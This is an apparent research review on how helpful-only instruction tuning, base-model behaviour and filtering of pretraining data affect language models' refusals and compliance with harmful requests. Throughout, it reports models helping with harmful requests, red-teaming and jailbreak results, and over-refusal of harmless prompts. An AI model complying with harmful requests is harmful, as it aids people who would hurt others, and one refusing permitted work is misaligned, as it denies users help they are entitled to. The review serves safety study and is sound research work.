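In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the LIMA dataset and had a language model pick the better of two replies. A version of Llama 2 7B trained on answers alone beat the normally tuned version 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time. Because the answers might reveal the requests by repeating them, the researchers removed most of the repetition in a test on another base model and got almost the same result.

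One proposed explanation is that base models can already match answers to requests. Researchers gave each model a request and compared the probability of its real answer with that of an answer to some other request. The real answer got the higher probability 80.4% of the time in the base version of Llama 2 7B and 77.4% in the tuned version. But the base model gave even higher probabilities to continuations that weren't answers. Training on answers raises the probability of answers in general, and the model already favors those that fit the request.

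Even narrow training can have this effect. Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on a single kind of task and then gave them ordinary requests. Llama 2 7B beat the normally tuned model 23.7% of the time after training on mathematics problems, 22.9% after poems and 16.9% after short Python programs. A model trained only to write poems could explain in prose how American states got their names. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to safety-test a model tuned for one task as if it were a general chatbot.

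Hewitt and colleagues also made a base model answer without training it, by adjusting its output with three hand-written rules. The rules made the reply more likely to end as it got longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. This version won 24.4% of the time. The base model often began mistaken refusals of harmless requests with some of these words, such as "I" and "We". If a base model does this often, training on ordinary demonstrations directly lowers the probability of the openings of refusals, which strengthens the weak pressure against refusing. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether their rules also reduced refusals of harmful requests.

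Winning a quarter of comparisons against a small model from 2023 is a modest result. Meta has not disclosed what Llama 2's pretraining text contained, so the text might have included demonstrations. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated their main tests on OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got similar results. OLMo's training text could still have contained ordinary questions and answers from the web, which would be consistent with the hypothesis that models learn how to answer from such text.

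### Where the answers change

If tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, a tuned model and its base model should predict the same tokens for most of an answer. Lin and colleagues tested this by taking answers from tuned models and finding the base model's most likely tokens at each position. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the tuned model's token was the base model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining differences were mostly in stylistic words, such as greetings and "However", and in words used in refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They were most common near the start of the answer.

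A tuned model and its base model can agree on most tokens and still differ in complex or important ways. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the weak program's moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. One early token can determine whether an answer becomes a list of instructions or an apology. The token comparison also gives the base model the tuned model's earlier words at every step, so it never has to start the answer by itself.

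*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) found that the result depends on the tuning method. The paper compared full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which freezes them and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the largest changes came in the first 5% of each sentence, and the rest stayed close to what the base model would have written. Using 52 or 326 times as much data made little difference to the quality of the answers. The paper concluded that LoRA mainly teaches a model how to begin a response.

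Full fine-tuning changed the wording throughout the answers. The fully tuned models also made more factual errors, often by borrowing details from similar training examples. The claim that tuning only changes how answers begin is therefore too strong, at least for full fine-tuning. But the practical conclusion still holds, because Hewitt and colleagues used full fine-tuning and found that training on answers alone was enough to make a model follow instructions. Ghosh and colleagues left out the safety part of their test set, so their results provide no direct evidence about refusals.

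A model can begin its answer with a promise to help and still refuse. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave safety-trained models prompts in which every example answer began with the same cheerful promise to help. When Llama 3.1 8B refused a harmful request after such a prompt, it began with the promise about half the time. It had copied the opening without becoming willing to do what it promised. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, almost never used the promise when it refused.

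### Why the habit can stop short

Helpful-only demonstrations contain only harmless requests, so answering every request and answering only harmless ones give the same loss on the training data. Which rule the model ends up closer to depends on what it learned in pretraining and on whether something about a harmful request distinguishes it from the requests in training.

Tuned behaviour often spreads well beyond the tuning examples. InstructGPT, for example, followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its tuning data. But some tuned behaviour appears mainly in response to particular kinds of request. The model that Hewitt and colleagues tuned on mathematics problems used the problems' distinctive notation when answering similar ones, but its replies to most other requests showed only slight traces of it. By contrast, a model tuned on records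 of chess games replied to almost everything with chess moves. The researchers suggested that this was partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

Another experiment by An and colleagues provides the best evidence that models can single out harmful requests. They added 100 refusals from the dataset behind *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) to 1,000 Dolly answers, but still left out all the requests. The refusals gave reasons, such as that the assistant would not help with a crime or with violence towards animals. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on four sets of unsafe requests rose from 43% to 64%. It refused 78% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 21% of the safe ones that resemble them. This training never paired a refusal with a harmful request, so the model must have learned to match refusals to harmful requests without being shown examples.

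Adding 100 refusals to normal tuning on pairs of requests and answers raised the refusal rate from 22% to 87%. Without those refusals, the model refused about half as often as one trained on answers alone, which refused 43% of the time. This might mean that seeing requests followed by help teaches a model to comply. But the judge counted any reply that made no attempt to give the requested information as a refusal, which could include irrelevant replies, and the model trained on answers alone gave more unacceptable replies to ordinary requests. The difference was also much smaller for some other base models, and it sometimes reversed with LIMA's data.

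A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still follow it. Models contain internal signals of whether a request is harmful, but tuning may not connect them to the decision to refuse. A model may also condemn an act when asked for its opinion, then help with the same act when told to. To learn the narrower habit of answering only harmless requests, the model has to recognise harmful requests and treat their harmfulness as a reason not to answer.

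### Examples in a prompt

Models can also learn from examples in a prompt, but these leave the parameters unchanged and influence only the current conversation. Tuning changes the parameters, so it affects every later conversation, even those with no examples in the prompt.

Dai and Patel tested how harmless examples affect models when the prompt also contains examples of an assistant helping with harmful requests. They wanted to know whether models learn a general rule that the assistant complies, or respond to what it complies with. If only the general rule mattered, harmless and harmful examples would have the same effect, but their effects differed in all four safety-trained models in the study.

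The researchers estimated how much each model's log-odds of complying changed as they added harmless examples while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. The harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply. If the researchers' formula uses natural logarithms, 31 harmless examples would lower the compliance rate from 50% to about 35% for Llama and 33% for Gemma. The harmless examples had no clear effect on OLMo 3.1 32B and slightly increased compliance in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

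Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples cued Llama and Gemma to act like the helpful and harmless assistant they had been trained to be. That assistant also refuses harmful requests, so examples of it answering ordinary questions can strengthen its refusals. The study didn't include a base model, which has had no such training, so the results don't show how helpful-only tuning affects one.

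Dai and Patel came closer to that question by repeating the experiment on versions of OLMo that its developers had published from several stages of training. After instruction tuning but before preference training, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. By the same calculation, 31 of them would raise a compliance rate of 50% to about 58%. After preference training, Dai and Patel could no longer detect the effect. They think the earlier version's refusals still depended on how cooperative it was in general, so encouraging it to cooperate also weakened its refusals. This evidence comes from a single family of models, but it fits the idea that instruction tuning can teach a general habit of answering, which later training makes more selective.

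## Whether tuned models comply more than their base models

If ordinary demonstrations teach a general habit of answering, a base model should help with more harmful requests after helpful-only tuning than before it. Most of the evidence supports this, but nobody seems to have published a clean test with hand-written demonstrations. The closest studies use a different kind of training, include some safety examples or don't score the base model. The best-known comparison of base models with their chat versions found that the chat versions refused more, but they had been trained to refuse.

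### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would start with one base model and tune a copy on demonstrations that include no refusals or other safety examples. Both models would get the same harmful requests in the same format, and the same judge would score their replies. Researchers would also need to repeat the tuning, because results vary by chance. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open assistants built on Meta's Llama models, gives average test scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 for three 70-billion-parameter models whose tuning differed only in the random seed.

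The format is the hardest thing to keep equal, because a tuned model is trained with a chat template that may not appear in its base model's training data. The 2024 research post *Base LLMs refuse too* modified the template for Google's Gemma 2 9B base model, which mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given the chat version's template. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 base model had no trouble with its own chat version's template.

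Small changes to the prompt can also have a large effect on refusals. According to a comment under the post, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the user's and the assistant's turns, and all of them when the prompt also introduced an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". If a study gives such an introduction to only one of the two models, it measures the effect of the introduction along with the effect of tuning.

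Base models are also hard to score, because they may ramble, echo the request, say they don't know how to help, or try to help and get everything wrong. The judge in *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) counted rambling as a refusal, whereas a search for refusal phrases counts it as compliance. The same rambling reply can therefore make a base model look more or less willing than its tuned version, depending on the scoring method. Separate labels for rambling, refusing and helping would avoid this.

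The measured compliance of base models also depends on the kind of test. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), an ordinary base model trained for the study produced harmful output 9.89% of the time on a completion-style test. In *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three Qwen3 base models complied with between 25.4% and 34.1% of the prompts in benchmarks made up of direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The studies used different models, so the test format may not explain the whole gap, but base models clearly have no single compliance rate.

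### Base models that refuse

The 2024 post compared three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B) with their chat versions on 100 harmful requests from the public collection JailbreakBench. The researchers generated each reply by always taking the most probable next token, and counted it as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%.

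The base models didn't necessarily help with the other 52%, since the search could miss refusals in unusual wording and some replies merely repeated the request. The researchers advised against reading much into the exact rates, which can change with small edits to the prompt. Their main point was that models can learn to refuse during pretraining, whereas many researchers had assumed that refusal came only from later training.

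The refusals from Qwen and Gemma often resembled a chatbot's. LLaMA 1's were short and blunt, and many were what the researchers called "incompetent refusals", which claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to carry it out. Refusals from its chat version, Vicuna 7B, contained long moral explanations. One of the researchers guessed that base models refuse so often because people on the internet constantly write that they can't help with something or don't know how to do it.

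If that guess is right, some of these refusals have little to do with harm. A model that has learned to output "I don't know how" may do so for questions about tax forms as well as bombs. Helpful-only demonstrations would probably remove this kind of refusal first, because their writers knew the answers or wrote as if they did. The tuned model would then refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the harm had never been the reason for refusing them.

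The post's comparison can't show whether helpful-only tuning makes models comply more than their base models, because none of its chat versions were tuned that way. The chat versions of Qwen and Gemma were safety-trained. Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it could copy ChatGPT's refusals. The rise from 48% to 90% therefore reflects training on refusals, whether the developers planned it or not.

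### Were they still base models?

Several commenters doubted that the newer models counted as base models in the usual sense. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes pretraining text that included instruction data and material written by earlier Qwen models. The post had tested Qwen 1.5 rather than Qwen2, but the commenters suspected that Alibaba had built both in a similar way. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Both Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 also came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text could contain ChatGPT's refusals.

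The researchers accepted this as a limitation but noted that LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, even though its training data was unlikely to include a chatbot's refusals. Meta had collected the web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the rest came from sources such as books and computer code. Pythia, whose pretraining text came from an older collection called the Pile, also refused some requests.

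This is good evidence against the claim that base models refuse only because they have copied ChatGPT. It doesn't show how much ChatGPT's text, instruction data or filtering contributed to the refusals of Gemma and Qwen. LLaMA 1's clumsier refusals suggest that the contribution could be large.

The dispute also affects how to interpret comparisons of a model before and after tuning. If the pretraining data already included many demonstrations, the base model is better at responding before tuning, and tuning improves it less. If the data also included a chatbot's refusals, there are more refusals for tuning to weaken. A recent base model could therefore show a smaller or larger rise in harmful compliance than an older one, even if both were tuned on the same demonstrations.

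### Anthropic's comparisons

The clearest early evidence that training for helpfulness makes models more harmful comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to language models and chose between two replies at each turn. For one dataset, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. For another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers trained preference models to predict these choices, then used the preference models' scores as rewards for training assistants.

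Assistants trained only for helpfulness were "far easier to red-team", or provoke into misbehaving, than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This may be because of the preference models used to reward them. A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful of two replies, so it tended to favour the more harmful one. Training an assistant with such a model would strongly reward compliance with harmful requests.

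However, before the preference training that produced these assistants, Anthropic had trained the base model to behave as though its prompt contained conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The study therefore shows how the effects of two kinds of preference training differ, but not how either would change an untouched base model.

In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Bai and colleagues started the same kind of training directly from a pretrained model, so they could follow a single model from its base version onwards. They chose 64 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and generated 256 replies to each at different points in training. Another language model, trained on crowdworkers' ratings, scored how harmful the replies were from 0 to 4. The model trained only to be helpful became more harmful during training, while the model trained to be both helpful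 and harmless became less harmful.

Crowdworkers also compared the models' replies directly. Their ratings of the helpful-only model's harmlessness fell in the later stages of training. The researchers thought this was probably because the model was becoming more willing to help with dangerous tasks such as making anthrax. But the ratings also fell for the model trained to be both helpful and harmless. The researchers had told workers to prefer a harmless reply that explained the problem over one that dodged it, and they suspected that this model had become more evasive. A lower harmlessness rating could therefore reflect either more compliance or worse refusals. The 0-to-4 scores don't have this problem, but the researchers warned that they might be poorly calibrated, because workers may have applied the scale differently.

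This is probably the closest published result to a direct test, and it supports the prediction. But the model was trained on preferences, not demonstrations, and its training included harmful requests. Bai and colleagues used the same prompts for every reinforcement learning run in the paper. By their count, about 674,000 were meant to provoke harmful replies and about 610,000 were ordinary requests. Training therefore rewarded the helpful-only model for seemingly helpful replies to harmful requests. A model tuned on harmless demonstrations gets no such training, so its compliance might rise much less.

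In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) avoided one common problem with scoring base models by putting an example conversation in the base model's prompt so that it would respond as an assistant. A second version had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour in its prompt. They also tested two kinds of model with stronger safety measures. In total, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from the four kinds of model. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no discernible difference between the base model with one example and the version with 14.

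At the largest size, the version with 14 examples even scored as slightly more harmful on an automated measure. The examples may have made the model both more careful and better at answering, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. The study didn't separate these effects, and it had no model trained for helpfulness alone. The measurements were also noisy. When other people rated a sample of the conversations on the same five-point scale, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

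### Open models at each stage of training

Some developers publish a version of their model after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives scores for one of its reasoning models after instruction tuning, after preference training and at the end of training. The score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 67.8 to 72.7 and then to 75.4, where higher means fewer compliant replies. Accuracy on XSTest, which also penalises over-refusal, stayed between 90.9 and 91.6. Later training made the model more resistant to harmful requests, with little sign of more over-refusal. These results don't show how instruction tuning changed compliance, because they don't include a score for the base model.

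The instruction tuning in such projects is not helpful-only either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points out that the tuning data for Tülu 3 already contain curated safety examples. The *Tulu 3* report also describes what happened when the researchers left those examples out. The table compares models with 8 billion parameters, all built on Llama 3.0 or 3.1 and trained only on demonstrations. The safety average combines several tests, and a higher score means a safer model. AlpacaEval 2 measures how well a model answers ordinary requests.

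| Tuning data | Safety average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 93.1 | 12.4 |
| Tülu 3 without its safety data | 74.7 | 12.4 |
| Tülu 2 | 70.7 | 8.9 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 47.8 | 6.5 |
| RLHFlow SFT V2 | 43.5 | 13.6 |

Models built on nearly the same base can differ by about 50 points in safety, depending mostly on how their developers tuned them. RLHFlow's model gave the best answers to ordinary requests and had the worst safety score, which fits the idea that a habit of helping can extend to harmful requests. But the full Tülu 3 model did almost as well on ordinary requests and was by far the safest, so a model can learn to answer well without becoming more willing to help with harmful ones.

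Leaving out the safety data lowered Tülu 3's safety average by 18.4 points but did not change its score on AlpacaEval, which tests answers to ordinary requests. The drop in safety therefore probably came from fewer refusals. However, the safety average includes XSTest, where refusing harmless prompts also lowers the score, so the 18.4 points do not directly measure harmful compliance.

Even the version without safety data is not a clean test of helpful-only tuning, because OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote many of the remaining answers and may have refused some requests. Removing a different part of the data, a large set of varied conversations called WildChat, raised the safety average to 95.2. This might mean that ordinary conversations slightly weaken refusals, but a two-point difference between single runs could easily be chance.

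Zhao and colleagues came closer to comparing tuned models with their base models. They scored Qwen3 base models before instruction tuning, then tuned the same models on mixtures with less and less safety data, down to none. The models became less safe as the safety data shrank. This trend compares tuned models with each other, so it shows the effect of leaving out safety data, but it doesn't by itself show whether a model tuned only on general data complies more than its base model.

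The scores from before tuning also count rambling as safe, because Zhao and colleagues defined a model's safety score as 100% minus its compliance rate. The smallest Qwen3 model averaged 29.8 on tests of abilities such as general knowledge and following instructions, compared with 70.3 for the largest. Some of the smallest model's safety score may therefore reflect an inability to answer harmful requests.

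Another part of the study shows that a model can become more capable without becoming more compliant. The researchers gave the base models an extra stage of training on both ordinary and safety-related reasoning. The smallest model's ability score nearly doubled, to 58.6, while its compliance rate fell from 30.4% to 8.4%.

### A model tuned mainly to follow instructions

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, shows how compliant a released assistant can be. Kim and Kim tested it and the instruction-tuned versions of three other open models of similar size. They used harmful requests from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct collections and the harmless prompts from XSTest. The table gives the share of prompts with which each model complied.

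| Model | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 25% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3% | 4% | 76% |

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports similar results for the same Mistral model on HarmBench. The model complied with 68% to 81% of requests, whether the researchers asked directly or used one of five jailbreak methods. The jailbreaks apparently made little difference because the model rarely refused even without them.

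These results don't show what Mistral's model was trained on, so it can't be treated as an example of helpful-only tuning. The model may have learned from some refusals, or from compliant answers to harmful requests. A tuned model's high compliance also doesn't show how compliant its base model was. The same limitation applies to a 2023 result in which a LLaMA model tuned without safety data gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 harmful requests.

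Kim and Kim tuned the base version of the Mistral model themselves, on 1,024 ordinary demonstrations and 256 safety demonstrations. The tuned model complied with at most 8% of the requests in either harmful collection, with the rate depending on how they worded the refusals. So pretraining didn't make the released model's high compliance unavoidable.

### Responding more or refusing less

A simple formula divides a rise in harmful compliance between responding more often and refusing less often. Let *R* be the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a real response, and *C* the share of those responses that comply. With 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned model, the rise is

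(*R*₁ − *R*₀) × (*C*₀ + *C*₁)/2 + (*C*₁ − *C*₀) × (*R*₀ + *R*₁)/2.

The part before the middle plus sign is the increase from responding more often, and the part after it is the increase from refusing less often. With the invented numbers from earlier, where *R* rises from 35% to 95% and *C* from 57% to 90%, responding more often accounts for about two thirds of the total increase.

None of the studies above gives all four numbers, but An and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on Dolly, allow a rough estimate. Raters accepted 5% of the base model's replies to ordinary requests and 96% of the tuned model's. The tuned model complied with 78% of unsafe requests. If each model responded to unsafe requests as often as it gave acceptable replies to ordinary ones, the base model could have complied with at most 5% of unsafe requests. Responding more often would then explain at least 47%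 of the rise in compliance, and possibly all of it, depending on what share of the base model's few responses complied.

That estimate probably exaggerates the effect of responding. A human rater can reject a reply that is a real attempt to help, so the base model may have responded to far more than 5% of unsafe requests. The estimate also wouldn't apply to newer base models. The Qwen3 models that Zhao and colleagues tested complied with about a quarter to a third of harmful requests before any tuning, so they must have responded to at least that many. Because these models have less room to improve at responding, any large rise in their compliance would depend more on a fall in refusals.

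Tuning isn't guaranteed to reduce refusal. Some of the mathematics-tuned models in the 2026 research post on helpful-only tuning still often refused harmful requests, so tuning seems to have improved their ability to respond much more than it weakened their tendency to refuse.

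## What harmful text in the pretraining data contributes

Helpful-only demonstrations contain nothing harmful, so if a tuned model can explain how a fraud works, it learned that in pretraining. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, deleting text on a specialised subject before pretraining left models largely ignorant of that subject. Deleting harmful text in general did not make models less willing to help with harmful requests, and may have made them more willing.

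A single piece of harmful text can teach a model several things. Suppose a forum user describes a scam aimed at pensioners, others mock the victims, and a few people object. A model trained on the thread can learn how the scam works, how people write when they mock victims, and what sort of plan draws objections.

Once a model is instruction-tuned, some of these lessons can make it more harmful and others can make it safer. Knowing how the scam works makes a compliant answer more useful, which raises the last factor in the product of responding, complying and giving usable help. The mocking style may hardly show until a prompt calls for it, as when InstructGPT was told to be offensive. A model that recognises a harmful plan may still help with it, but refusal training can build on that recognition. If the model already distinguishes scams from ordinary questions about pensions, a few refusals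 may be enough to teach it to decline the scams. Deleting the thread from the pretraining data removes the objections along with the instructions and the style.

### How much harmful text web corpora contain

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) includes an early count of toxic documents in the pretraining data of GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. The paper counts a document as toxic if Perspective API gives it a score of at least 0.5. By that standard, about 340,000 of the roughly 8 million documents were toxic, or 4.3%. That was about twice the share in an open imitation of the corpus (2.1%), even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit forums when collecting its data. At least 40,000 of OpenAI's documents had appeared as links on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted.

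Newer estimates are similar but use a broader definition of harm. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) examined a million pages from each of three current sources: Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections made from it. They used GPT-4o to check for hate and violence, misinformation and other ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. GPT-4o labelled pages that promoted harm "toxic" and pages that only discussed it, such as news reports or guides for recovering addicts, "topical". Depending on the source, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic and another 3.4% to 10.6% were topical.

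A filter that searches for alarming words can easily delete both a guide to buying drugs online and an article on why people get addicted to them. Topical pages like the article may be more useful for recognising harm, because they often explain what is wrong with it.

The labels are imperfect. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages and Perspective API found 51%, so the 2020 figures probably missed a lot of toxic text. GPT-4o was right about 87% of the pages it flagged. But Mendu and colleagues chose test pages that included many harmful ones, so on the ordinary web, where most pages are harmless, a larger share of its flags would be mistakes. Some models flag far too much. When Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B for this job in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), it gave a student's project for motorised sunglasses a harm score of 4 out of 5, citing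 self-harm and radiation.

Most counts also come from samples. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, cite a 2021 estimate, based on about 1% of Common Crawl's files, that 2% to 6% of its pages contain hate speech and about 2% contain sexually explicit material. A sample of that size can give a good average and still miss a small cluster of pages on one dangerous subject. To make complete searches possible, Altemir Marinas and colleagues built an index of 1.5 terabytes of text in French, German, Italian and Swiss German that can be searched in under two seconds.

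A few per cent of the pretraining data is a lot of text. The 1.7-billion-parameter models in some of the experiments below were trained on 600 billion tokens. If 2% of that were harmful, it would come to 12 billion tokens. By comparison, InstructGPT's demonstrations had fewer than 13,000 prompts.

### How base models reproduce the style

Base models can reproduce an abusive style without being asked to. Gehman and colleagues gave five base models the openings of sentences and had each model continue every opening 25 times. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 50% of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. If the risk were the same for every harmless opening and every try, the 50% would correspond to about 2.7% per continuation.

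They then trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. When the documents were non-toxic, the share of harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. When they were toxic, it rose to 77%. The style of a model's output depends on its training text, but extra training on non-toxic text didn't erase what the model had learned before. After toxic openings, it still produced something toxic 59% of the time.

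These models date from 2018 to 2020 and had no instruction tuning, so the results are weak evidence of how a tuned assistant would respond to someone who politely asks for help with a scam.

### Reasons for keeping it

Meta did not filter toxic text out of Llama 2's pretraining data, according to its 2023 report on the model. It wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and worried that heavy filtering would remove text about some groups of people. It also expected safety tuning to need fewer examples if the pretraining data included toxic text.

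Research supported the first two reasons. Longpre and colleagues had found in 2023 that filtering toxic text made models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. Gehman and colleagues had warned that automated toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English, so a filter based on the detectors' scores would remove too much of that text.

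Developers now speak more favourably of filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had publicly mentioned efforts to filter harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company removed insults, instructions for weapons, or both, and the experiments suggest that this choice makes a large difference.

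### Removing specialised knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering can keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology, research that could help make weapons as well as medicines. The filter searched each document for 6,178 technical terms. The strict version dropped every document that contained enough of them, which came to 8.4% of the main pretraining text. A milder version used the same filter for most of pretraining, but in the final stage it added a classifier that could keep documents the word search had flagged by mistake. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

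The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, so they also reported results for the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models 34.7% and 33.9%, where random guessing would give 25%. Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

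The filtered models lost little of their other ability. The mildly filtered model scored 44.7% on a broad test of general knowledge, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered one, and did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading.

The effect of filtering also lasted through further training. When the researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, the models were far more resistant to relearning it than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

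Deleting knowledge doesn't help if the model can get it elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. An assistant with a search tool could do the same, although the researchers point out that a person could then use the search tool directly. Replacing the missing knowledge with documents that another model had rewritten to be false gave no clear benefit over filtering alone.

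This is good evidence that a model gets specialised harmful knowledge from a small, identifiable part of its pretraining text. It isn't evidence about willingness to follow harmful requests, because the models had no separate instruction tuning and the test consisted of biology questions, not requests for help with an attack. A filtered model might agree to such a request and give a worthless answer, like the assistant that recommended a non-existent app for hacking wifi.

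### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues focused more on willingness. They scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text, code and other data. They trained one model on everything and another only on text with a score of 0.

For other models, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite text scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain what was harmful. For example, a page with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles about ethics, which they called moral education.

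All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and almost never complied with harmful requests afterwards. To test how well this held up, the researchers tuned the models again on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this second round of tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
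| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests five percentage points more often than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns, having never seen any. This is plausible, but the gap is modest for a comparison of two pretraining runs, and some of it could be chance. The evidence for rewriting is stronger, since each addition lowered compliance and the total reduction was large.

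Moral education lowered compliance by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten text, although Maini and colleagues describe it as the most helpful addition. Compliance was lowest after moral education was added only because it came last. The researchers added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the table can't show what each would do alone.

For another version, the researchers put a special warning marker in harmful passages throughout pretraining. This model complied with only about 8% of requests after the mathematics tuning, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning. The models in the table averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on tests of general ability, so none of the changes reduced general ability much.

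Another test gave models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete before any instruction tuning. The ordinary base model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, and the model with the safety changes did so 11% of the time. But the second model's pretraining data included many examples of someone declining a harmful request, which are in effect safety demonstrations moved from instruction tuning to pretraining. The comparison therefore shows that base models can learn to refuse from such text, but not that removing harmful text makes them safer.

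### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the pretraining data. They pretrained models of about a billion parameters on C4 and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the data, depending on the model. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so that models with more toxic text didn't have less of anything else, and trained each version twice.

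They expected the toxic text to give the model a clearer internal signal for toxicity. A language model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions in its internal state, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measured the entanglement of concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept shares nothing with any other, and 1 means that it points along the same line as another concept. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, most features had an entanglement of about 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled, but became less so as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in clean text, its direction may similarly be mixed up with unrelated concepts, so that pushing a model away from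 toxicity also disturbs other things.

The results from the larger models fit this idea. Those pretrained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements. Linear probes also identified toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal state of the model trained on the most 4chan text than from that of the model trained on none.

The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifted the model's internal state away from the toxic direction as it generated text. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

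| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
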